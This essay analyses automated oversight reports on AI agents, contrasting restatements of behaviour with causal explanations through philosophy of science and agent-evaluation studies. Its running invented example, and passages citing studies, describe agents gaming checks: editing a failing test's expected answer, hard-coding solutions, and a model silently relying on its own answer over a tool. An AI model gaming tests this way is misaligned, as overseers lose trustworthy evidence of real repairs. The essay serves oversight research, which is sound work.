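# Restating Behaviour and Explaining It in Automated Oversight Reports

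## What separates a report of what a system did from an explanation of why?

An automated oversight report is a text in which a language model tells the people responsible for an AI system what the system did and, often, why. Such reports are needed mostly because there is so much material to review. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Its work leaves a log, a term that *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses for any record that the use of an AI system generates, from prompts and replies to terminal commands and error codes. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which an agent had to do a piece of machine-learning research and write the paper. The agent and its helpers produced almost 13 million tokens, the word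 fragments that language models read and write. Hardly anyone has time to read that much, so another model reads it and writes up what it found.

Besides getting the events wrong, the write-up can describe them correctly but then restate them in different words where a reader expects the cause.

### Kinds of report and their readers

The transcript audit is the broadest kind. A model reads the log, labels what happened at each point and writes an account of the run. Pilditch and colleagues' tool, Transect, places such labels on a timeline beside recorded events and links each label to its place in the log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need this sort of analysis because a pass or fail result hides too much. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or copied the patch from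 the project's version history.

Failure diagnoses start from a run that went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the core task, failure attribution, as finding the decisive step that introduced the failure, and lists debugging, auditing and improving agents as its uses. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) defines the task more broadly, as determining whether the agent failed, why, and when failure became inevitable. The output can look very complete. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) describe a "Failure Attribution Report" with a primary cause, any secondary causes, the affected components, a diagnostic explanation and a confidence value.

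Incident reviews follow harm or a near miss in actual use. They normally describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, and a language model can draft either part. Some incidents must be reported by law. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice on draft guidance, describes how Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

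Other reports draw on what happens inside the model. A language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to turn an activation into a short English text. Anthropic's plainer account of the same method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes how the company used it in safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release.

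The readers of these reports are developers, outside evaluators, companies that deploy agents, and regulators. They may have to decide whether to fix a prompt or a tool, retrain the model, release it, or withdraw it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, used automated log analysis, found a major bug in one scaffold (the software around a model that supplies its tools and prompts), and removed that scaffold from its analysis. These decisions are mostly attempts to change what happens next, so it matters whether the report gives a cause.

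### One edit, three reports

In an invented example, a team tells a coding agent to repair a function that fails one of its tests. The agent leaves the function alone and changes the test's expected answer to match what the broken function returns, so the test now passes. Three oversight reports each give an answer to why the agent did this.

- **Report 1:** The agent edited the test because it put passing the tests above fixing the fault.
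- **Report 2:** The agent edited the test because a sentence in the task made "all tests green" the condition for finishing.
- **Report 3:** The same claim as in Report 2, with a result added. The edit occurred in 24 of 30 runs with that sentence and in 4 of 30 runs without it.

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum and what is offered to explain it the explanans. They disagree about what makes an explanans good, but a team that has to change something mainly needs causes. Here the explanandum is that the agent, told to repair a function, edited the failing test instead. The explanans in Report 1 is that the agent put passing the test above fixing the function. Anyone who knows that the agent made the test pass and left the fault in place already knows this, so the clause after "because" adds nothing. Report 1 is a restatement, meaning a sentence offered as an explanation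 whose content is already in the description of the behaviour.

Report 1's only evidence for the agent's motive is the edit that the motive is supposed to explain. The agent may have a standing tendency to favour passing tests, and such a tendency could be a real cause of the edit. But then the claim should have consequences beyond this run, for example that the agent also edits tests in other projects and under other instructions, which could be checked. Report 1 contains no such predictions or checks.

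Report 2 contains a causal claim, which is a statement that changing one thing would change another, or at least its probability. The sentence about green tests was there before the agent did anything, and we can describe it without mentioning the edit. Still, it may not have caused the edit. The log of a single run shows the sentence and then the edit, but it also shows other possible causes, such as a test file that the agent had permission to change. The agent might instead have picked up the habit in training, which the log would not show. So Report 2 is a hypothesis that we can test by deleting the sentence and running the task again.

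The numbers in Report 3 come from an intervention, meaning that the team changed one factor and held the others fixed. They ran the same agent on the same code with the same tools, with and without the sentence. The agent edited the test in 80 per cent of runs with the sentence and in about 13 per cent of runs without it. There were only thirty runs in each condition, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of that size.

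In four runs, the agent edited the test although the task contained no such sentence, so something else can also cause the edit. If the sentence never discourages an edit, about four of the 24 edits made when it was present would have happened anyway. In six runs, the agent saw the sentence and left the test alone. Report 3 therefore supports the claim that the sentence makes the edit much more likely for this agent on this task, but leaves open how it does so inside the model.

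### What the confusion costs

A team that has only Report 1 and mistakes it for the cause could choose the wrong remedy. They should rewrite the task if the sentence in it was responsible, but may have to retrain the agent if it learned the habit in training. Report 1 fits both cases equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either remedy. The team could withdraw an agent when deleting one line would have removed most of the problem.

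The team also can't use Report 1 to predict when the behaviour will recur. According to that report, the agent will edit tests whenever it puts passing them above fixing the code, but the team can only tell that it has that priority by checking whether it edited the test. With Report 3, the team can search its task templates for the sentence. If other tasks behave like this one, which is a generous assumption, the team would expect roughly 240 edited tests over 300 tasks with the sentence and 40 without it.

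The team could lock the test file without explaining why the agent edited it. That would stop this particular edit and may well be worth doing, but an agent that cannot touch the test could instead return hard-coded solutions, a behaviour Kirgis and colleagues also list.

Part of the problem is that Report 1 is plausible. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the behaviour. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all. The agent may have written in its working notes that it needed the tests to pass, and quoting that note would make the report more convincing. But Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, warn that such reasoning traces are the agent's own account and can differ from what drove its behaviour. Because the report states a reason, the question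 looks settled and nobody runs the sixty trials.

### Untested causes in real reports

A diagnosis made from logs alone tends to go no further than Report 2. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls an attribution read from a log an "untested hypothesis" until a rerun has checked it. Its tool keeps the run up to the suspect step, edits the plan or instruction there, and lets the agents continue. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the hypotheses, leaving a large share undecided even after reruns. Different edits could each rescue the same run, which makes it doubtful that there is always one step to blame. Nag and colleagues work from the recorded trace without rerunning the agent. The "primary cause" in their reports is a stage of the agent's work, such as planning or tool selection, or an attack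 on it. Naming this cause narrows the search, but it is still a hypothesis.

Writers can easily use causal wording that their evidence doesn't support. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model label faults in agent runs, and found that inconsistent state tracking (the agent losing track of the current situation) was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. They write that it "reduces success probability by 49%", but the figure comes from comparing finished runs, and a hard task could cause both the inconsistent tracking and the failure. Kirgis and colleagues tell evaluators to avoid causal claims unless they have an experiment, or something close to one, that targets the factor in question.

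Pilditch and colleagues keep to that standard. In their research run, the agent used only about 22,000 tokens to think up solutions, compared with 2.9 million to write the manuscript and 7.8 million to review its own work. They suggest that the agent may have preferred tractable work, that the scaffold may support scientific work badly, or that the reasoning may have happened where the transcript does not record it. Without further evidence, saying that the agent produced few ideas because it preferred polishing the paper would repeat the flaw in Report 1. Pilditch and colleagues propose changes to try, including different starting permissions, different tools and a reworded brief, and call their own analysis "descriptive rather than confirmatory".

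The same problem is more serious for readings of internal states, because the method's own score can look like a check on the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues jointly trained a verbalizer, which turns an activation *h* into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*, to minimize the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can score well by identifying the right state while being wrong about what the state does. They imagine a reading that describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt activation. They define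 a reading as faithful when the role it gives a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. Checking this requires altering the state and observing what the model does.

This seems right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to generate hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses by other means. In one test they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Saying that the model ignored the tool only restates the behaviour to be explained. The readings suggested an explanation, which was that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer. A separate method for tracing influence inside the model supported this account.

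In another of their cases, a reading led to a problem that a developer could fix. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the readings referred to Russian well before any appeared in the output, as though the model took the user for a native speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language, and they later found such data. This supports the hypothesis but does not test it in the way that Report 3 tests Report 2. A test of that kind would involve retraining the model without the bad pairs and seeing whether the switching stopped.

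### What plain description is good for

Much oversight does not require knowing why a system behaved as it did. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if the concern is whether a coding agent deletes databases, identifying a few incidents may be enough. They also examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeds five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. They could make this large correction to what people believed about 13 models without explaining why any of them behaves as it does.

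Descriptions need checking too. Pilditch and colleagues used a language model to label the research run, and it marked only 2 of 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. They acknowledge that it may have missed some, because each output could have only one main label.

Report 1, if its description is accurate, is useful in the same way. The team learns from it that the fault is still in the function and that the passing test is not evidence of a repair, so somebody should reopen the bug. Copying the same sentence into the "root cause" box would be a mistake.

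## What makes a statement explanatory?

According to Report 1, the agent edited the test because it put passing the tests above fixing the fault. This may be completely accurate, but a statement needs more than accuracy to explain something. After decades of work, philosophers of science still disagree about what else it needs. Most of their accounts rule out explaining a fact by that same fact, though for different reasons, and the differences matter for oversight reports.

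### Deduction from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) introduced the terms "explanandum" and "explanans". One of its examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside. It then rises because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. This account combines particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury conduct heat and expand. Together they entail the drop and the rise.

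Hempel and Oppenheim require four things of an explanation. The explanandum (the statement of what is to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable at least in principle, and be true. The same argument given before the event is a prediction, so they hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its explanans could have served to predict the event.

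Most everyday explanations fall short of this. We say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Report 2 also falls short because it cites the sentence about green tests without any general claim about what such sentences do. Report 3 gives a frequency, but the 1948 paper leaves statistical laws aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later accepted such laws, but only if they made the outcome highly probable. Wesley Salmon dropped that condition and required only that an explanation cite the factors that change the outcome's probability. Salmon's version suits oversight better. If a sentence raised the rate of edited tests from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, an edit would still be unlikely in any one run, but a team would want to know about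 the sentence.

Hempel and Oppenheim accept motives in explanations, since a desire and a belief that exist before an action are conditions like any others. They object to motives conjectured after the action, with no way to test for them and no general law about what they lead to. They make the same complaint about "entelechy", a vital force that some biologists invoked to explain living things. Gravitational fields are also invisible, but physics provides ways to test for them and laws about how bodies move in them, while those biologists provided neither for entelechy. Hempel and Oppenheim write that "explanatory power never resides in a concept", so naming the agent's state, for example "test-passing priority", explains nothing until somebody adds how to detect it and what it leads to.

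### A fact that deduces itself

One problem with treating explanation as deduction is that every statement follows from itself, and so would explain itself. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of deducing that Mary is blonde from the law of gravitation and the fact that Mary is blonde and blue-eyed, where the deduction doesn't need the law. They exclude such cases by requiring that the statement being explained not follow from the particular facts alone.

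Partial overlap is harder to exclude, because even what looks like a textbook explanation can contain it. Suppose we explain why *a* is Q by saying that everything that is P is also Q, and that *a* is P. "*a* is P" is logically equivalent to "*a* is P or Q, and *a* is P or not Q", and "*a* is Q" is equivalent to "*a* is P or Q, and *a* is Q or not P". The premise and conclusion share the part "*a* is P or Q", and the rest of the conclusion follows from the law alone. Hempel and Oppenheim show that whenever an explanation of a particular fact needs its particular premise, part of the fact explains itself. They found no natural line between acceptable and unacceptable overlap and did not draw one, which gives reason to doubt that we can catch restatements just by measuring how much content two sentences share.

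Hempel and Oppenheim did exclude another kind of trick by requiring that it be possible to verify the particular facts in an explanans without verifying the explanandum. From the law that all metals conduct heat, one can deduce that Mount Everest is snowcapped by adding the premise "if this law holds for the Eiffel Tower, then Everest is snowcapped". The premise is true, but anyone who accepts the law can verify it only by verifying that there is snow on Everest.

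The rule excludes Report 1 if "put passing above fixing" only describes the edit, but accepts the report as a hypothesis if the phrase describes a lasting tendency.

Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not extend their definition to explanations of general patterns. One can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a statement that combines them with Boyle's law of gases, but this only uses Kepler's laws to explain themselves. Deducing them from Newton's laws is a real explanation, and Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion for distinguishing the two. An explanation in an oversight report can be circular in the same way, for example if it states that an agent edits tests because it edits tests and skips documentation.

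### Flagpoles and contrasts

One can also deduce a fact without explaining it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. One can use the same laws to deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Deductions can also include irrelevant facts. No man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so if John Jones takes them, one can deduce that he won't become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon argued that an explanation has to cite causes, and neither the shadow nor the pills caused the fact deduced from them. Auditors routinely make inferences like the one from the shadow. They can infer from the edited test that the agent had permission to change the file, but the edit does not explain why it had permission.

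Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, instead treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question that contains a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. "Because he was hungry" answers only the first question. Van Fraassen's medical example is paresis, a late effect of syphilis that only some untreated patients develop. If a mother asks why one of her sons has it and the others don't, the answer is his untreated syphilis. But if the question is why he has it and the other members of his country club don't, and they all had untreated syphilis too, there is no answer.

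"Why did the agent edit the test?" is ambiguous in the same way. The contrast may be with leaving the test failing, deleting it, or repairing the function. The sentence in Report 2 gives the agent a reason not to leave the test failing, but it does not obviously favour editing over deleting or repairing, since all three would leave no test failing. Report 3 compares editing with everything else the agent did, so its numbers support that contrast. A team that wants to know why the agent did not repair the function would have to count the repairs separately.

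Contrast fixes the question, but we still need a way to determine which answers are relevant. One proposal that van Fraassen discusses is that a good answer makes the event more probable than its alternatives. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by that measure the vitamin explains the recovery even if it has no effect. Van Fraassen concedes that the flagpole is a counterexample to this proposal too, and he appeals to context instead. In his story, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, and the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. But surely the man's wish for such a shadow explains the height, since it came before the tower and caused him to build it that high. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that context alone does not solve the old problems. Anything can explain anything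 unless van Fraassen limits what counts as relevant, and if he does, he has to accept that explanatory power is something objective beyond a theory's fit to the observations, which he denies.

### Mechanisms

Much recent work holds that to explain something is to describe the mechanism that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) traces this view to several writers, among them Machamer, Darden and Craver, who define a mechanism as entities engaged in activities such as pushing or attracting. The usual example is the nerve impulse, which biologists explain through channels in the cell membrane that open and close in a certain order. Carl Craver uses the term "mechanism sketch" for an account that leaves out important steps. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing its mechanism, and Report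 3 likewise shows a cause without revealing how it works.

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that the same law can help explain one fact but only restate another. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It helps explain why the balloon popped, because it shows how the heating would have expanded the gas. But if somebody asks why gases expand when heated, the law only describes the expansion more precisely, and explaining it requires an account of the molecules. "You can't explain something merely by describing it differently", they write, though they allow that some redescriptions have explanatory content.

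The same statement can explain one fact and only restate another. "This agent tends to edit failing tests" may help to explain why one run ended in an edit, but it doesn't explain why the agent has that tendency. For that, Siegel and Craver would want at least some detail, though not all of it, about the parts inside the agent and how they work together. Terms that only sound like names for parts don't provide this detail, and the psychologist Bernhard Hommel calls their use pseudo-mechanistic explanation.

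Mechanists disagree about what makes one part of a mechanism act on another. Machamer, Darden and Craver distrust general theories of causation and rely on specific verbs. This works in biology, where observations usually support a verb like "opens", but anyone can write that time pressure "suppressed" an agent's caution without such support. Craver later adopted the philosopher James Woodward's general test for causal relevance.

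### The interventionist condition

Woodward's view is that causes are factors one could in principle use to change their effects. X is a cause of Y if, for some values *x* and *x′*,

P(Y | do(X = *x*)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = *x′*)).

Here P(Y | …) is the probability distribution of Y, and do(X = *x*) means that somebody sets X to *x* from outside instead of finding it at that value. This intervention may affect Y only through X. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, whose formulation of the idea differs somewhat from Woodward's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses both.

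The difference between setting a value and finding it rules out the false explanations above. A storm is more likely when the barometer is found to be low, but forcing the needle down doesn't change the probability of a storm. Similarly, lengthening a pole's shadow by lowering the lamp doesn't change the pole's height, although changing the height does change the shadow. In Report 3, X is whether the task contains the sentence and Y is whether the agent edits the test. The two estimated probabilities are 0.80 and 0.13, so the condition holds.

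For Woodward, an explanation should also tell us what would have happened if things had been different, and the wider the range of changes it covers, the better it is. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring for many extensions, but fails once the spring is stretched too far. Report 3 covers a single change, the presence or absence of one sentence. A report on how the rate of edits varies with the wording of that sentence would explain more.

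Report 1 can appear to pass even if it only restates the behaviour. Let Y be 1 if the agent edits the test and 0 if it does not. Let X be 1 if the agent puts passing above fixing and 0 if it does not. If "puts passing above fixing" refers only to the edit, then X = Y by definition. Setting X to 1 gives an edit with probability 1, and setting X to 0 gives an edit with probability 0. By the formula alone, the priority looks like the strongest possible cause.

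The only way to set X is to set Y, so the supposed experiment is to make the agent edit the test and then note that it has edited the test. Nobody has changed one thing and observed another, so the formula needs a rule about which pairs of variables can go into it. David Lewis required cause and effect to be distinct events, which neither overlap nor imply each other. For example, a person's speaking does not cause his speaking loudly. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, quotes this requirement and agrees with its aim, but finds the usual talk of logical connections and overlapping parts too unclear to apply to variables. He proposes a condition of independent fixability, under which two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect if one could set each of them to any of its values while separately setting the other to any of its own.

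"Could" is meant broadly here, so a combination is impossible only if logic, mathematics, meaning or the basic structure of the system rules it out. In a narrower sense of "could", every cause that always produced its effect would fail the test. A sentence that led to an edit in every run would still be distinct from the edit, because a team could leave the sentence in and lock the file to prevent the edit.

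Two yes-or-no variables give four combinations to check. The table lists them for each of three factors that a report might cite as the reason for the edit. The numbers come from the runs in Report 3.

| Combination | The sentence was in the task | The agent "put passing first", where this just means the edit | The agent tampered with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor present, edit | 24 runs | Possible | Possible |
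| Factor present, no edit | 6 runs | Impossible | Possible, for example by deleting a test |
| Factor absent, edit | 4 runs | Impossible | Impossible |
| Factor absent, no edit | 26 runs | Possible | Possible |

The sentence passes because all four combinations occurred, but the priority fails because its definition excludes two of them. "The agent edited the test because it tampered with the tests" fails for the same reason as Lewis's example. Nobody can change a test's expected answer in this way without tampering, just as nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. A restatement that is vaguer or more specific than the behaviour still makes at least one combination impossible.

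The test of independent fixability applies to what the words refer to, so shared vocabulary is a poor guide. Woodward's example is the desire to drink beer as a cause of drinking beer. The two descriptions share nearly all their words, but a person can want beer without drinking any, or drink it out of politeness without wanting it. All four combinations of wanting and drinking are possible, so the desire can be a cause. Passing the test shows only that a factor could be a cause. A barometer reading and a storm are also independently fixable, but the barometer does not cause the storm.

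### The dormitive virtue of opium

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. Siegel and Craver use this well-known phrase as their example of an empty explanation. If having a dormitive virtue just means making people sleep, nobody could add or remove the virtue without adding or removing that effect, so independent fixability fails in the same way as it does for Report 1.

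Still, the answer is not wholly empty. People might fall asleep after taking opium because they expect to, or because doctors give it at bedtime. Someone who attributes the sleep to a power of the drug denies this and places the cause in the opium. That claim could be false, and there is a way to check it. Give some patients opium and others a dummy pill that looks and tastes the same, and tell them all the same thing, so that their expectations stay at some fixed level *e*. The claim implies that

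P(sleep | do(opium), do(expectation = *e*)) > P(sleep | do(dummy), do(expectation = *e*)).

The two probabilities differ, so there was something in the drug to look for, and chemists eventually isolated morphine from opium. The doctor's answer therefore has some value for someone who wonders why a particular patient fell asleep after a dose, because it narrows the search to the drug. It has no value for someone who already knows that the drug is responsible and wants to know how it works, which seems to be what the examiners were asking.

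"The agent has a tendency to edit tests" could have the same modest value if its author means that the cause lies in the agent and not in the task. The team could check by giving the same task to other agents. If nearly all of them edited the test, the task would be the more likely cause. The agent and the task can also both contribute. Report 3 shows that the sentence strongly affects this agent, but another agent might ignore it.

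### Reasons as redescriptions and as causes

Some philosophers have thought that explaining an action by a reason is always a kind of redescription. Suppose a driver raises an arm, and we explain this by saying that the driver wanted to signal a turn. A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that such an explanation identifies the action as signalling. We cannot say what the desire is without mentioning the action desired, so he thought the two were not distinct in the way cause and effect must be. If he was right, every report that cites an agent's reasons for an action redescribes that action, as Report 1 does, although it might still be illuminating.

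Elizabeth Anscombe agrees with only part of this view, though people often group her *Intention* (1957) with it. She argues that one action can have many true descriptions. A man who works a pump is moving his arm, supplying a house with water and, if the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. She also distinguishes motives from what she calls mental causes, and holds that giving some kinds of motive invites us to see the action in a certain light. But she does not treat reasons as mere restatements. Revenge, for example, refers to a past injury, a separate event that might not have happened. Her case also does not depend on Melden's argument about logical connection.

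Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a reason can redescribe an action and also cause it. On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Somebody can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a driver who wants to signal might raise an arm just to wave at a friend. Davidson thought we need causation to explain the difference between having a reason while acting and acting because of it.

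Davidson also answered the argument from logical connection. Causation holds between events, however we describe them. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is also true. That sentence is trivial, but A still caused B. Similarly, calling a red shoulder a sunburn redescribes it and also identifies the sun as its cause.

Davidson's side largely won this argument. Woodward reports that philosophers eventually agreed that the logical-connection argument was flawed, and the independent fixability criterion also allows ordinary desires to be causes. But he adds a qualification that closely fits Report 1, which is that if somebody insists that anyone who drinks beer must, by definition, have wanted to, the desire can't be fixed independently of the drinking and so can't be its cause. Davidson showed that a reason can be a cause, but not that any particular stated reason was one. And "the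 cause of B caused B" is true but doesn't help someone prevent B. A report has to describe the cause so that readers can identify it without already knowing the effect.

Another unresolved worry about mental causes is that if the physical state of the brain is enough to produce an action, the desire seems to contribute nothing. Many philosophers have used interventionism to answer this "exclusion" argument, and others have recently challenged their answer. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) construct what they consider the strongest version of the challenge and propose a way to overcome it.

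### When a goal or disposition has content

In an oversight report, a stated goal or disposition has content when it predicts behaviour in other situations. This follows from Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements that motives be testable and come with general laws, even if those laws are only rough tendencies.

If an agent has a standing priority to get tests to pass, we would expect it to edit the test even when its instructions do not mention passing tests. A rival claim is that the agent follows the stated finishing condition to the letter. This claim predicts that an agent told to "finish when you have explained the fault" will explain the fault and leave the test alone. Both claims fit the original run, but they predict different behaviour under this instruction, so the team can find out which is better.

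Report 3 is evidence against the unqualified priority, because the agent left the test alone in 26 of 30 runs without the sentence. Either the priority is much weaker than Report 1 suggests or it depends on how the task is worded. A report that included this condition would be much more informative.

A disposition explains nothing if its defenders can fit it to any result. Hempel and Oppenheim borrow Edgar Zilsel's example of a town after a long bombardment, where we would find collapsed morale and defiance equally easy to understand. A reviewer can likewise attribute an edited test to eagerness to finish and an untouched one to caution. To avoid this, the reviewer should state what the disposition predicts before looking at new runs.

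Even when a vague disposition predicts behaviour fairly well, it can also leave unclear what would change that behaviour. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses when a variable is fit to serve as a cause, using the example of total cholesterol. The total combines kinds of cholesterol that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind is raised. "Putting passing first" could similarly cover a habit from training, a misreading of the task or a belief that the test was wrong. Retraining might correct the habit and a clearer brief might correct the misreading, so the team cannot tell from the label alone what would happen if they "changed the priority".

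Something can also predict an outcome without causing it, as the barometer does. If a disposition predicts edits across many projects, the team can use it to judge where to expect trouble. To learn whether the disposition produces the edits, they would have to change it and see what happens to them. Researchers now run experiments of this kind on language models.

### Explanations that are not causal

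The discussion so far has relied on causes, but some good explanations do not seem to be causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of philosophers now reject the assumption, common until recently, that all explanation is causal. If they are right, a statement that fails Woodward's condition may still explain something.

Mathematical explanations are perhaps the clearest case. In a well-known example of Marc Lange's, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and her technique makes no difference. Oversight reports could contain good explanations of this kind. If two tests require different outputs for the same input, no agent can write a function that passes both, and the contradiction explains why this agent didn't. Knowing about the contradiction is also more useful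 than knowing anything the agent did during the run.

Constitution poses a more serious problem for the test of independent fixability. The motion of a gas's molecules is an excellent explanation of its temperature, but the two are not distinct, so nobody can change the temperature while keeping every molecule at its present speed. Failing the test therefore shows only that one thing did not *cause* the other. To show that the statement is also empty, we have to ask whether it contains anything beyond the description of the behaviour. An account of the molecules plainly does, and so would an account of an agent's behaviour in terms of its internal parts.

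On the unification view, developed by Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, we explain facts by showing that many of them fit a few patterns. Newton's principles connect the motion of the moon, the tides and the paths of projectiles. A reviewer would do something similar on a small scale by finding that edited tests, hard-coded answers and skipped checks all occur mainly when the agent can see its own score. This finding would be useful even before anyone tested whether the visible score was the cause, because the reviewer could use it to predict what unread logs contain.

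Classification is the most doubtful of these cases. An accurate entry in a bird guide is "merely descriptive", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and does not explain why the bird looks as it does. But a doctor who classifies a rash as measles tells us a good deal, because we already know what causes measles and how it develops. Calling the agent's edit "reward hacking", which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, falls in between. The label is informative to the extent that the cases it covers share causes or remedies, and it merely renames the edit if they share only the description.

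The objection shows that an explanation need not be causal, so a grader who marked down every non-causal statement would penalise some good explanations. It does not make Report 1 explanatory, because that report mentions no other cases, no internal parts, no constraint on what the agent could have done and no class of behaviour with known causes. Woodward's condition also still applies to any remedy a report recommends, whatever kind of explanation precedes it, because advising a team to change X to prevent Y implies that changing X would make a difference to Y.

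## How do reports restate behaviour while sounding causal?

The words after "because" may only restate the behaviour they are meant to explain. This is harder to notice when the wording is new, or when it mentions a motive or an earlier event. The table sorts such explanations into six forms, with examples about the invented coding agent that changed a failing test instead of repairing the function. Beside each example is a question to ask before accepting the sentence as a causal explanation.

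| Form | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "It edited the test because it altered the expected answer." | Do the two halves of the sentence describe the same event? |
| Category label | "It edited the test because this was a case of reward hacking." | What do we learn from the category that we couldn't already see in this run? |
| Goal or trait read off the act | "It edited the test because it cared more about passing than fixing." | What evidence is there for the goal apart from this edit? |
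| Chronology offered as cause | "It ran the tests, saw one fail, opened the test file and changed it." | Which earlier step made the difference, and how does the writer know? |
| List of accompanying conditions | "It edited the test in a long task, with write access and little budget left." | Did the same conditions hold in runs where the agent left the test alone? |
| Symptom named as root cause | "The release failed because the function returned wrong values." | What made that happen? |

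A synonym, a category label and a goal inferred from the edit all restate the edit. A chronology or a list of conditions usually contains facts that we couldn't infer from the edit, such as how much budget was left. But those facts are already in the log, and the writer adds only the suggestion that they mattered. Naming a symptom as the root cause does explain something, since the wrong values explain why the release failed. But the team repairing the function already knows about those values and wants to know where they came from.

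### Psychologists and accident investigators

People wrote explanations like these long before language models did. In *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Hommel (2019) complains that most explanations in his field put a phenomenon into a broader category that nobody understands any better, specify the conditions under which it is likely to occur, or name some brain activity that accompanies it. In his shortest example, psychologists say that some sights and sounds attract more attention than others because they are more salient, which means that they have more power to attract attention.

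Other cases are harder to spot because they involve a lot of research. People press a left-hand key faster when the signal for it appears on the left. One influential model sorts such effects into types according to how the signal and response match, with five types at first and eight later. According to Hommel, psychologists regard a new finding as explained once it fits one of these types. But the model assumes that an irrelevant feature of the signal can activate a response. Experiments had already shown that this happens, and the model does not explain how.

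Hommel makes a similar objection about the right temporoparietal junction, a brain area that is often active when people work out what somebody else will do. Some researchers have said having this area explains how we read other minds. Anyone who thinks the mind depends on the brain already expects some area to be active, so this area's activity alone explains little. We would learn more from knowing what input the area receives, what it does with that input and what it passes on.

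Hommel wants every explanation to specify parts and how they work together, as when a car's movement is explained by its engine, transmission and wheels. This is too strict for most oversight. Report 3 identified a cause the team could remove, although it described none of the agent's parts. A list of conditions explains nothing only as long as nobody has varied them. Hommel's "most" is also his own judgement. He discusses five areas of research and says he could have picked others, but he doesn't count how many explanations fail.

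Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a related complaint about accident investigation in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). If a crew did not check an automated system, an investigator may write that the crew was complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that such labels replace one broad term with another instead of breaking the behaviour into parts that someone could examine. They add that nothing seems to count as evidence against the labels and that people apply them far too widely.

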